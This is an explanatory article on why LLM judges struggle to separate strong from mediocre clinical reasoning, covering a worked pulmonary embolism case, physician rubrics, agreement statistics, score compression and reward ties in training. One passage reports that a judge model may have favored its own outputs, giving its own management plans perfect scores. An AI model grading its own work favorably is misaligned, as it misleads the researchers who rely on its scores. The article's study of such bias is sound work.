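# Why language-model judges fail to separate good from mediocre clinical reasoning

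## What does a language model do when it grades clinical reasoning?

Clinical reasoning means gathering and weighing a patient's findings to reach and justify a diagnosis and a plan. Medical teachers grade it in trainees, and researchers now grade it in large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted or trained to score a piece of written reasoning or to choose the better of two. It is useful only if better reasoning gets higher scores. Some studies have found judges that give excellent and mediocre reasoning nearly the same score, while others have found judges that tell the two apart or that grade more harshly than physicians do.

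### Why grading moved from physicians to models

Researchers use language models to grade clinical reasoning mainly to save physician time. An open-ended answer to a clinical case can be long, and marking it takes medical training. In the study protocol *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Agha, Jalil and colleagues (2026) estimate that scoring one response on an instrument with 13 subdomains takes 15 to 20 minutes. They plan to score 3,600 model answers in the main phase, which would take a single physician 900 to 1,200 hours at that pace.

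Studies have therefore used small panels, often from one hospital or specialty. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, point out that other physicians might not have given the same scores. Even their own collection of 9,217 physician scores, drawn from seven studies, comes from only 11 graders. Teaching hospitals have a similar shortage. According to *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, supervisors have little time to give feedback on trainees' notes and have different standards for what a good note contains.

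Older automatic methods were inexpensive to run but did not directly measure the quality of reasoning. Multiple-choice accuracy shows whether the answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. Word-overlap metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE compare an answer's wording with that of a model text, and a medically wrong sentence can share most of its words with a right one. An LLM judge can grade free text against written criteria, and its use has grown quickly. In a search covering January 2023 to February 2026, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 healthcare studies that used one.

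### What there is to grade

Medical educators have no agreed definition of clinical reasoning. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) treats this as a settled finding and adopts its own working definition, divided into six provisional, overlapping dimensions. Two studies can therefore both report a "clinical reasoning" score but measure different things, because each defines the term through its own scoring rules, or rubric.

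A judge also has access only to the reasoning written in the answer. Teachers usually assume that a trainee's note is a fair account of the trainee's thinking, but that assumption is weaker for a model. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment on medical multiple-choice questions in which Afolabi and colleagues removed the steps of a model's written reasoning one at a time. Only about one removal in ten changed the model's answer. Some of the other steps may have mattered but repeated information found elsewhere in the reasoning, and the experiment cannot distinguish these from steps the model did not use. A high score from a judge therefore applies only to the written explanation, because grading the text cannot show how the model arrived at its answer.

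### Two answers to one case

A hypothetical case helps define "mediocre". Ten days after a knee replacement, a 66-year-old man develops sudden breathlessness and pleuritic chest pain, which sharpens when he breathes in. His heart rate is 108 beats per minute. He has no fever, and his electrocardiogram is normal apart from the fast rate. His D-dimer, a blood marker of clot breakdown, is high. His eGFR, an estimate of how much blood the kidneys filter, is 22 mL/min/1.73 m², which puts him in stage 4 (of 5) of chronic kidney disease.

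Two answers give pulmonary embolism (PE), a clot in the arteries of the lung, as the most likely diagnosis. This is reasonable. On the Wells score, a standard bedside tool, the patient gets 1.5 points for recent surgery, 1.5 for his heart rate and 3 because no other diagnosis is likelier. His total of 6 is above the cut-off of 4 for "PE likely" in the current US guideline, the *Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism* by Creager, Barnes and colleagues (2026). The answers differ in what they say besides the diagnosis.

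**Depth** is the extent to which an answer weighs the findings for and against each serious possibility. The mediocre answer only lists pneumonia and heart attack as alternatives. The strong answer treats the absence of fever as evidence against pneumonia and the electrocardiogram as evidence against a heart attack, but states that neither finding rules out the diagnosis.

**Logical rigor** is whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. In the mediocre answer, the raised D-dimer confirms the embolism, so there is no further test. But D-dimers are fragments of fibrin, the protein mesh of a clot, and *Risk Stratification in Pulmonary Embolism* describes them as a sign of fibrin forming and dissolving in general. This also happens in a ten-day-old surgical wound, so this man's D-dimer could be high with or without an embolism. According to Creager and colleagues, a low value can exclude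 embolism when the clinical probability is low or intermediate, while a raised value is a reason for imaging. The strong answer includes a CT scan of the lung arteries, or a ventilation/perfusion scan if he cannot have the CT. *Assessment of adherence to acute pulmonary embolism management guidelines*, a registry from one centre, found that physicians made a related mistake, ordering D-dimers for patients whose high clinical probability called for imaging first.

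**Contextual accuracy** is whether the advice fits this particular patient. The mediocre answer recommends enoxaparin at the full dose, 1 mg per kg of body weight twice a day. For many patients that would be ordinary treatment, since enoxaparin belongs to the low-molecular-weight heparins, the guideline's usual first choice among injected anticoagulants. The kidneys clear these drugs, however, and in a man with an eGFR of 22 they can build up and cause bleeding. Creager and colleagues advise an adjusted dose, once a day, when clearance is reduced. The US drug label, reproduced in NDC List's *FDA Label for Lovenox*, has separate regimens for patients with a creatinine clearance below 30 mL/min. (Creatinine clearance and eGFR are related estimates, not the same number, so a careful physician would calculate the former before choosing the dose.)

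All three flaws are subtle. A physician would mark the reasoning down for them, although the text reads well and the diagnosis may be right. The flaws can also overlap. For instance, someone could describe the overlooked kidney function as a lack of depth.

### One grading call

To grade the mediocre answer, a program first assembles a prompt. The prompt normally contains an instruction to act as a grader, the case, the answer and the rubric. It may also contain a reference for comparison, either a correct diagnosis or an expert's written reasoning. Some researchers add a few graded examples to show the standard they expect. The prompt ends with the required output format.

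The judge then generates its reply one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and the score is part of that reply. The judge doesn't calculate the score separately unless the prompt asks it to, for example by adding up points over several criteria. Buckley and colleagues required each reply to contain a numeric score and a free-text justification in JSON, a format that software can parse. Their program retried up to twice and lowered any score above the rubric's maximum to the permitted range. If a score was still missing, the program filled in the value farthest from the physicians' score, so a failed call counted against the judge.

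If the judge gives its score first, the justification that follows cannot have influenced the score. This is one reason for "chain-of-thought" prompts, which ask the judge to give its reasons before the score. Even then, it remains uncertain whether the expressed reasoning determined the score.

The prompt also limits which errors any grader could find. If the program sends only the answer and the rubric, and the answer never mentions the kidneys, the enoxaparin dose looks unremarkable. A physician with the same two documents would have no grounds to object. Before blaming a judge for missing a contextual error like this one, one has to check that the prompt included the eGFR.

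### Formats of grading

In pointwise grading, the judge scores one answer at a time on a scale, say 1 to 10. Agha and colleagues report from earlier reviews that most medical studies use this method. It is simple, but the judge scores the strong and the mediocre answer in separate calls, so nothing in the procedure prevents it from giving both an 8.

Pairwise grading puts both answers in one prompt and has the judge pick the better one. The choice is only relative, so the winner may still be poor, and a preference alone does not show how much better it was. The number of calls also grows quickly with the number of answers. Comparing every pair among 100 answers takes 4,950 comparisons, while pointwise grading takes 100 scores. Because a judge may favor whichever answer comes first, Li and colleagues list randomized order among the standard precautions.

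Checklist grading splits the judgment into separate criteria that an answer either meets or does not meet, and a program adds up the points. HealthBench, a set of healthcare conversations with criteria written by physicians, gives each criterion its own weight, which can be negative for harmful content. For the man with the knee replacement, a checklist might award points for requesting imaging and for adapting the anticoagulant to his kidney function, and subtract points for full-dose enoxaparin. This narrows the judge's task, which Jiang and colleagues see as a way to make grading more consistent, but the physicians who write the checklist must now anticipate the flaw.

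Any of these formats can work with or without a reference. Jiang and colleagues describe two collections that supply one. MedR-Bench has 1,453 patient cases with reference reasoning derived from published case reports, and MedThink-Bench has 500 medical questions with step-by-step expert rationales. Without a reference, the judge has to rely on medical knowledge from its training, unless the designers let it retrieve guidelines or drug information. The content of the reference also matters. If it contains only the words "pulmonary embolism", both answers match it equally well.

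### Three physician rubrics

Physicians developed the R-IDEA score for human trainees. Schaye, Miller and colleagues, in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, published in 2021, built it to rate the assessment section of hospital admission notes. It runs from 0 to 10:

- Interpretive summary, 0 to 4: one point each for key risk factors, the chief complaint, the time course, and precise medical terms or unifying concepts.
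- Differential diagnosis, 0 to 2: full marks for a list of possible diagnoses that the writer states and ranks explicitly.
- Explanation of the leading diagnosis, 0 to 2: one point for one objective finding, two points for two or more.
- Explanation of alternatives, 0 to 2: the same count, for at least one alternative.

An R-IDEA score of 6 or more marks high-quality documentation, and 53% of the study's 252 notes reached it. The notes were weakest at explaining alternatives, averaging 0.49 out of 2. R-IDEA scores reasoning mainly by whether its elements are present. The raters did not have the full medical charts, and they assessed whether a note demonstrated reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate.

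The 19-point rubric comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomized trial in which 50 physicians worked through cases with or without GPT-4. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) considered diagnostic accuracy alone too shallow a measure, so they also scored the steps leading to the diagnosis. Participants name three candidate diagnoses and earn 1 point for each plausible one. For each candidate, they can earn up to 2 points for supporting findings and 2 for opposing findings. The final diagnosis is worth 2 points and the proposed next steps another 2. Graders check whether the supporting and opposing findings are correct. These findings account for 12 of the 19 points, so someone with the wrong final diagnosis can still score well.

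The Bond score is much closer to a test of the diagnosis. It comes from *Differential Diagnosis Generators*, a 2012 evaluation by Bond, Schwartz and Weaver of computer programs that list possible diagnoses. An answer can score 0, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and it gets 5 if its list includes the correct diagnosis. It gets no points for giving evidence for or against the diagnosis.

The table shows how the three sets of rules apply to the constructed case. The assumptions are that both answers open with a complete summary and rank their diagnoses, and that the mediocre one cites surgery, pleuritic pain and heart rate as evidence for embolism.

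| Rubric | Mediocre answer | Strong answer | Where the difference arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond score (0–5) | 5 | 5 | No difference |
| R-IDEA (0–10) | 8 | 10 | Explanation of alternatives |
| 19-point rubric | about 7 | up to 19 | Evidence for and against each diagnosis; next steps |

The mediocre answer scores two points above the R-IDEA threshold for high quality. The two answers score far apart on the 19-point rubric, mostly because they differ in depth. The mediocre answer also loses the rubric's two points for next steps through its D-dimer error, because it requests no imaging. None of the three scoring methods penalizes the enoxaparin dose, because the Bond score covers only the list of diagnoses, R-IDEA covers the written diagnostic reasoning, and the next steps in the 19-point rubric are steps to evaluate the patient further. To penalize the dose, a grader needs criteria for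 treatment, such as the case-specific criteria that Buckley and colleagues use for the Grey Matters management cases.

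## How can a judge agree with physicians and still not tell good from mediocre?

Researchers usually validate a judge by having it score answers that physicians have already scored and reporting how closely the scores match. A close match does not guarantee that the judge can tell an excellent answer from a mediocre one. Most measures of agreement combine leniency (how generously the judge scores overall) with discrimination (how well its scores separate better answers from worse ones), and some barely reflect discrimination at all.

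### Leniency and discrimination

A lenient judge gives higher scores on average than physicians do, and a severe judge gives lower ones. Discrimination is the ability to score better answers above worse ones, whatever the average. A judge that scored every answer exactly one point below the physicians would be severe but would discriminate perfectly. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would not discriminate at all, yet it would match the physicians most of the time if most of the answers were good.

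Conversely, a judge's scores can agree poorly with experts' scores even when the model's internal activations contain information about quality. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 score news summaries. On fluency, the models' agreement with experts was −0.42 and −0.11, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simple classifiers trained to predict the experts' ratings from the models' activations reached 0.56 and 0.60 on new summaries.

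How much a judge's severity matters depends on how the scores are used. If a rubric has a cut-off, as R-IDEA does, a lenient judge would pass notes that physicians would not, even if it ranked every note correctly. For choosing the better of two answers, only the order matters. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that severity clearly mattered when scores were used as absolute marks. It did not show that severity changed which judges agreed best with human raters, though its test could have missed small effects.

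### One hundred answers

Suppose physicians score 100 answers to clinical cases on a scale of 1 to 5. They give 50 excellent answers a 5 and 50 mediocre answers a 4. A lenient judge gives a 5 to 96% of the excellent answers and to 90% of the mediocre ones, and a 4 to the rest.

| | Judge gives 5 | Judge gives 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians give 5 | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Physicians give 4 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
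| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

Exact agreement is the share of answers that get the same score from both graders, here (48 + 5) / 100, or 53%. Within-one-point agreement also counts scores that differ by one point. It is 100% here because no two scores in the table differ by more than that, and it would still be 100% if the judge chose between 4 and 5 at random.

Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between the two scores, ignoring its direction. The judge is one point off on 47 answers and correct on the other 53, so its error is 47 / 100 = 0.47. An error of about half a point matters here, even on a 5-point scale, because excellent and mediocre answers are only one point apart. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would do only slightly worse, with an error of 0.50.

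Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would give:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In this formula, p_o is the observed exact agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the graders' scores were unrelated. The physicians give a 5 to 50% of the answers and the judge to 93%, so by chance both would give a 5 to 0.50 × 0.93 = 46.5%. Both would give a 4 to 0.50 × 0.07 = 3.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.53 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On longer scales, researchers often use quadratic-weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 5 against a 1 counts sixteen times as much as a 5 against a 4. With only two scores in use, both versions give the same result.

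The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers and not from the graders:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance between answers and σ_w² is the variance between graders scoring the same answer. A common version, ICC(2,1), also counts it as disagreement when one grader consistently scores higher than another. In the example, the variance between answers is about 0.015. The variance between graders is about 0.235, of which 0.091 comes from the judge's higher average. The ICC is 0.015 / 0.250, or 0.06.

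AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination directly. It is the chance that a randomly chosen excellent answer scores higher than a randomly chosen mediocre one, with ties counting half. Here, the excellent answer scores higher when it gets a 5 and the mediocre one gets a 4, which happens in 0.96 × 0.10 = 9.6% of pairs. The two tie when both get a 5 (0.96 × 0.90 = 86.4%) or both get a 4 (0.04 × 0.10 = 0.4%). The AUC is therefore 0.096 + 0.868 / 2 = 0.53, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

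Leaving out the ties would make this judge look much better. Of the 13.2% of pairs that are not tied, it orders 73% correctly. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports real figures of this kind for models judging how relevant a passage is to a search. The models were right in more than 85% of comparisons without ties, but they declared a tie in roughly 24% to 45% of all comparisons, and did so more often as the gap in quality narrowed.

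### Clinical studies with the same pattern

Buckley and colleagues count a judge's score as accurate if it is within one point of the physicians' on the 0–5 Bond score, or within 10% of the scale on the other rubrics. They also report quadratic-weighted kappa, and the two measures sometimes diverge. They trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, to reproduce physicians' R-IDEA scores. With training examples in their natural proportions, the judge had 77% accuracy and a kappa of 0.51, which they attribute to a collapse toward the most common scores. When they repeated examples from the rarer score ranges, accuracy rose only to 79%, but kappa rose to 0.72. On emergency-department cases, training raised accuracy from 87% to 91% but lowered kappa from 0.68 to 0.60.

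A judge can also improve on a yes-or-no task without ordering answers any better. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had judges flag incomplete answers to patients' medical questions. They added graded examples and more explicit instructions to a prompt that had Llama 3.3-70B use a five-point scale. On HealthBench questions, this raised F1, which combines the share of incomplete answers that a judge flags with the share of its flags that are right, from 0.42 to 0.75. The judge flagged more answers, which helped because 77% of the answers in the dataset were incomplete. But the AUC, which measures how well the judge's scores separate complete from incomplete answers, barely changed, from 0.65 to 0.64. On a three-point scale, however, the same model's AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63.

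### Adding plainly wrong answers

We now add 50 plainly wrong answers to the example, and the physicians and the judge give each of them a 1. The judge's scores for the original 100 answers don't change. The table also includes a severe judge that gives every excellent answer a 4 and every mediocre answer a 3.

| Statistic | Lenient judge, 100 answers | Lenient judge, with 50 wrong answers added | Severe judge, 100 answers |
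|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 53% | 69% | 0% |
| Within-one-point agreement | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.47 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Kappa | 0.06 | 0.53 | −0.33 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| ICC(2,1) | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.12 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| AUC, excellent against mediocre | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

The lenient judge's correlation with the physicians rises from 0.12 to 0.97 because most of the variation now lies between wrong answers and acceptable ones, which the judge tells apart without error. The judge still cannot tell a 5 from a 4. Even the AUC can mislead if it compares the wrong groups. Comparing excellent answers with all the others would give an AUC of 0.77, because half of the others are now plainly wrong.

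The severe judge looks worse on most of these figures than the lenient judge does on the mixed batch, but it orders every pair correctly. Adding one point to each of its scores would correct them. No such adjustment can help the lenient judge, because it gave a 5 to 48 excellent answers and 45 mediocre ones, and any rule that changes its 5s changes them all in the same way.

The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, so it doesn't change if one judge scores every answer higher by the same amount. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore screens judges first by correlation and then by kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compares three judges in a similar way. Their agreement coefficient and rank correlation were nearly identical, which indicates that the judges disagreed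 about which answers were better. If they had only used different parts of the scale, the rank correlation would have been high and the agreement coefficient low.

Human experts' scores can also look more discriminating than they are. In *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior* (Zhang, 2026), nine experts rated 60 pieces of advice from a specialized chatbot, a general chatbot and standard leaflets. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.93 across all 60 but lower within each source. The sources' average ratings differed clearly (5.06, 4.47 and 4.15 out of 6), while ratings of advice from the same source hardly varied. The 0.93 is therefore weak evidence that the experts could rank two answers from the same chatbot, although it is good evidence that they could tell the sources apart.

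### Why a low value can be misleading too

The values within each source are lower because of range restriction: the ICC falls when true quality varies less, even if the judge's errors stay the same size. Suppose a competent judge's disagreements with physicians have a variance of 0.25. On answers that run from useless to excellent, with a variance in true quality of 2.25, the ICC is 2.25 / (2.25 + 0.25) = 0.90. On answers from a few strong models, where true quality has a variance of only 0.10, it is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.25) = 0.29. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* reports the same effect in quality-of-life ratings of health states with increasing cognitive impairment. The ICC fell as impairment increased because the scores varied less, not because the raters agreed less.

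Kappa falls for a related reason when one score is much more common than the others. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) uses data from two examiners who classed dogs' eyes as fit or unfit for breeding. They agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes (88%), but kappa was only 0.18. Almost all the eyes passed, so chance alone would produce 86% agreement. When Kowalska and colleagues changed the data to make passes and failures about equally common, with the same 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77. The original 0.18 was still informative, because a separate index of agreement on the failures was only 22%, which gave little sign that the examiners could agree on which eyes should fail.

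Range restriction can also be wrongly blamed for low agreement. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o score four models' answers to 40 cases about choosing devices for blood-vessel treatment. The intraclass correlation (ICC) between the two judges was 0.15 overall and ranged from −0.15 to 0.05 for individual models' answers. Dinc and Ardic attribute the negative values to a ceiling effect, in which scores are so close to the maximum that they vary little. This is plausible for GPT-4o's answers, which got 95% of the points from one judge and 85% from the other. But it does not explain the lowest ICC, which was for Llama 3.3 70B, whose answers got only 56% and 63%. No physicians scored the answers, so the study cannot show which judge was closer to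 expert opinion.

Measuring physicians on the same answers helps to tell a poor judge from a narrow set of answers. If a second group of physicians reached a kappa of 0.70 with the first on the 100 answers above, the lenient judge's 0.06 would be its own failure. If they also reached 0.06, the answers might be too similar for anyone to separate, or the rubric too vague. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, apply this idea to judges of software. They compare each human rater with the median of the other raters, and the judge with the median of the whole panel. They also warn against selecting the items on which humans disagreed most, because this automatically lowers the measured human agreement and can make a judge appear to beat the humans without being any better.

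### What tied scores do to rankings and training

Suppose one model wrote the 50 excellent answers in the example and another wrote the 50 mediocre ones. The physicians' average scores are 5.00 and 4.00, while the lenient judge's are 4.96 and 4.90. The judge's gap of 0.06 has a standard error of about 0.05, which is too large to rank one model above the other. With 500 answers per model, the standard error would fall to 0.016, and the better model would almost certainly come first. A judge that is nearly useless for comparing two answers can therefore still rank two models with enough answers, provided that its slight preference reflects quality rather than something else, such as length.

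*Preserving What Matters* (2026) describes judges of summaries whose scores no longer helped select the best model. On three public benchmarks scored from 1 to 10, five models differed by at most 0.41 on one measure, and every average for avoiding hallucination was at least 9.97. In Dinc and Ardic's study, the size of the gaps depended on the judge. Out of 480 points, the totals Claude gave to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 1.5 Pro were within 24 points of each other, while the totals GPT-4o gave to the same answers differed by up to 173.

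Ties are a bigger problem when a program uses the scores to pick the best of several answers to one question. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. It gave the same score to 67% of pairs. If it had used the 20 values equally often, only 5% of random pairs would have tied, so its scores must have clustered on a few of them. Among four candidates, at least two shared the top score 99% of the time, which left the choice effectively random. Some of these answers may have been equally good, but the judge picked a winner far more often when it compared two answers directly.

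Developers also use judges' scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question. Training then depends on each answer's advantage over the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If every answer in a group earns the same reward, training has no answer to favor over the others. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) shows this for questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. Each answer's advantage, which is based on the difference between its reward and the group mean, is zero. The gradient, which determines how training changes the model, is therefore also zero. A judge that gives every answer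 a 5 has the same effect, even when the answers differ in quality.

With three excellent and three mediocre answers in a group, the lenient judge would give all six a 5 in 0.96³ × 0.90³ = 64% of cases. If it gave one answer a 4 and the others a 5, the advantages would be −2.24 for the 4 and +0.45 for each 5, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies the one-point difference. In 27% of such groups, the answer with the 4 would be an excellent one.

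Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, designed two rewards to preserve differences within groups of six answers. Before training, their 14-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 0.362 on heart-related HealthBench questions. Training on one overall score from the judge raised this to 0.412, while training on the new rewards raised it to 0.498 and 0.502. A checklist with fixed weights reached only 0.396, so separate criteria were not enough on their own. The new rewards also gave more credit for meeting long lists of criteria, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from having fewer ties.

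## Do judges' scores really bunch at the top?

Judges' scores sometimes bunch at the top. In one large benchmark of clinical second opinions, nine out of ten reports got the maximum score for coherent reasoning. On other tasks, capable judges gave much lower scores than physicians did. A judge's leniency depends on the model, the cases and the prompt. Score compression, where a judge's scores vary less between answers than experts' scores do, appears more consistently, although some judges avoid it on some tasks.

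### Near-perfect reasoning in AI Consilium

In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 190 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), a series that favors unusual and difficult cases. For each case, a model first wrote separate opinions in up to five specialist roles, such as radiology or surgery. It then simulated a discussion among these roles and wrote a final report. Each model did this once in free-form prose and once in a structured format, which gave 3,040 final reports.

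The judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that was also one of the eight models under test. It scored each report on eight criteria, with a separate call for each, from 0 (not met) to 3 (fully met and clinically convincing). A 2 meant the report was mostly adequate but had a noticeable limitation. The judge gave a 3 to 90.4% of the reports for coherence of reasoning, 81.5% for identifying and prioritizing the patient's problems, and 80.9% for the differential diagnosis. Two randomly chosen reports would therefore both get a 3 for coherence about 82% of the time, and in those cases the score could not rank them.

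Scores for the final clinical conclusion were far lower, and 62.8% of them were 0 or 1. The judge returned no score on this criterion for about a tenth of the reports. Bokov and colleagues explain the contrast by saying that the models reason well but struggle to turn that reasoning into a definite and suitably cautious conclusion.

The judge did give lower coherence scores to the lead specialist role's reasoning alone, before the discussion. That reasoning averaged 2.52, and the eight models ranged from 1.95 to 2.95. The final reports averaged 2.82, and in the structured format six of the eight models averaged between 2.81 and 2.97. The discussion may have made the reasoning more coherent, or it may only have made the reports read better. Telling which would require physicians' scores for the same reports, and no physician scored the 190 cases.

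### How closely the judge matched physicians

Bokov and colleagues tuned the judge's prompts on a separate set of 110 cases, using scores from six physicians. They kept each criterion's definition and scale fixed and searched for a short additional instruction that would bring the judge's scores closer to the physicians'. GPT-OSS-120B wrote 25 new versions of this instruction for each criterion. The researchers selected the version with the lowest mean absolute error on training cases, then measured its error on validation cases.

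The table shows the judge's average score on the 3,040 final reports and its validation error before and after the search. All figures are in points on the 0–3 scale. The last column is inferred from the published averages, as explained below.

| Criterion | Average score, final reports | Error before search | Error after search | Validation ratings that fit the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning coherence | 2.82 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 9 |
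| Problem prioritization | 2.80 | 0.630 | 0.704 | 9 |
| Differential diagnosis | 2.79 | 0.722 | 0.556 | 6 |
| Data use | 2.66 | 0.778 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Management | 2.59 | 0.889 | 0.500 | 6 |
| Factual grounding | 2.37 | 1.222 | 0.630 | 9 |
| Safety | 2.19 | 1.000 | 1.074 | 9 |
| Final conclusion | 1.40 | 1.667 | 1.667 | 6 |

The search nearly halved the error on factual grounding and management, but it did not reduce the error on coherence, the criterion with the most maximum scores. An error of 0.889 is almost the distance between "mostly adequate" and "fully met".

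Mean absolute error ignores direction, so this figure does not directly show that the judge was lenient. But the judge averaged 2.82 out of 3, so even if physicians gave every report a 3, its scores would be only 0.18 points too low on average. If its error on the final reports was also 0.889, at least 0.71 points of that error would have to come from reports that physicians scored lower than the judge did, and the physicians' average could be no higher than 2.29. On that assumption, physicians would have found noticeable limitations in many reports that the judge gave a 3.

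The assumption may be wrong, because four models working together produced the validation texts, which included single-specialty opinions as well as final reports. Bokov and colleagues do not report the distribution of the physicians' scores, which would be the simplest check. They also planned to compare the judge with a baseline that always gives the median training score, but report no result for it.

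The validation set also seems to have been tiny, possibly three case assessments, although the plan set aside 30 cases. Physicians and the judge both gave whole-number scores, so the average error in any one run is a whole number of points divided by the number of ratings. The average error for coherence was 8/9 in all three runs, which fits nine ratings. The averages for the final conclusion fit six ratings, and those for the choice of specialists, a separate criterion, fit three. Three case assessments would produce exactly this pattern, because coherence applied to three parts of each assessment, the final conclusion to two and the choice of specialists to one. The count is uncertain because larger multiples of these numbers would also fit. If coherence had only nine ratings, changing one by a point would shift its average error by 0.11.

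### Why the final conclusions scored so low

The low scores for final conclusions are also hard to interpret, because the judge's validation error on this criterion was 1.667 points. A grader that gave every report 1.5 on the 0–3 scale would have had a smaller average error, since it could never be more than 1.5 points away from a physician's score. The published error includes a penalty for calls that returned no score, so a few such calls could have raised it.

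The final conclusion was also the only criterion for which the prompt included the published diagnosis. For coherence, the judge had only the case and the report. The contrast between the two criteria could therefore come from the models, as Bokov and colleagues believe, or from the judge being stricter when it has an answer to compare with. The study did not score the same conclusions with and without the diagnosis, which would separate these explanations.

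Gaps in the case texts may also have contributed. One calibration case, about an 8-year-old boy with a growing lump in his right breast, refers to a table of laboratory results and to chest imaging but includes neither. The free-form report left open whether the lump was a benign enlargement of breast tissue or a benign tumor, and recommended reviewing the missing results first. That is sensible when information is incomplete, but the physicians' scoring rules give a 1 to a conclusion that lists possible diagnoses without taking a clear position.

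GPT-OSS-120B, the judge, gave a perfect 3 to every one of its own free-form management plans that it scored, while the other models' averages ranged from 1.70 to 2.77. Bokov and colleagues acknowledge that it may favor its own work. The perfect average does not prove this, because the judge also gave GPT-5.6-Sol a perfect average for management in the lead specialist's reasoning. It ranked GPT-5.6-Sol first overall and itself second.

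GPT-OSS-120B is not lenient everywhere. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five judges with physicians on 6,853 yes-or-no decisions about whether a HealthBench answer met a criterion. GPT-OSS-120B marked criteria as met 3.8 percentage points less often than the physicians did, and GPT-5 nearly 19 points less often. Some larger open models were too lenient, accepting almost all the criteria that physicians had marked as met but also many that physicians had rejected.

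### The same judge, harsh and lenient

Buckley and colleagues provide the broadest comparison with physicians. They used GRAND-ROUNDS, their collection of physician scores, to test eight untrained judges on five tasks. The judges had the published rubrics but no examples of how the physicians had applied them. Three were leading proprietary models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.

On diagnostic cases from the NEJM's clinicopathological conferences, physicians gave an average of 88% of the maximum Bond score, while GPT-5 gave 80%, Gemini 77% and Claude 71%. Any bunching at the top here was in the physicians' scores. On the cases with the 19-point rubric, physicians and Gemini both averaged 74%, while GPT-5 averaged 59% and Claude 57%. On R-IDEA, Gemini gave higher scores than physicians, at 91% against 86%.

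Claude was the harshest of the three on the NEJM conference cases but the most lenient on emergency-department cases from a Boston hospital, where it averaged 82% and physicians 78%. Both tasks use the Bond score, so the rubric alone cannot explain the reversal. The reversal also means that a fixed correction would not work on every task. Adding 17 percentage points to Claude's scores would match the physicians' average on the conference cases and on the 19-point rubric, but it would raise Claude's average on the emergency cases to 99%, 21 points above the physicians'.

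The next table shows each judge's agreement with physicians, followed by quadratic-weighted kappa. Agreement again means a score within one point on the Bond score and within 10% of the scale elsewhere.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM conference cases (Bond score) | 74% (0.56) | 83% (0.62) | 87% (0.65) | 92% (0.68) |
| Emergency cases (Bond score) | 91% (0.77) | 86% (0.73) | 87% (0.72) | 88% (0.66) |
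| Diagnostic cases (19-point rubric) | 28% (0.48) | 68% (0.80) | 30% (0.54) | 67% (0.92) |
| Consultation notes (R-IDEA) | 82% (0.81) | 78% (0.71) | 75% (0.58) | 77% (0.83) |
| Grey Matters management cases | 84% (0.88) | 80% (0.88) | 71% (0.86) | 95% (0.90) |

Severity alone could explain much of the low agreement, 28% and 30%, on the 19-point rubric. Two scores count as agreeing only if they are within 1.9 points of each other, and Claude averaged about 3.2 points below the physicians and GPT-5 about 2.9. Like the severe judge in the hundred-answer example, both models may have ordered the answers well despite their low agreement and kappa.

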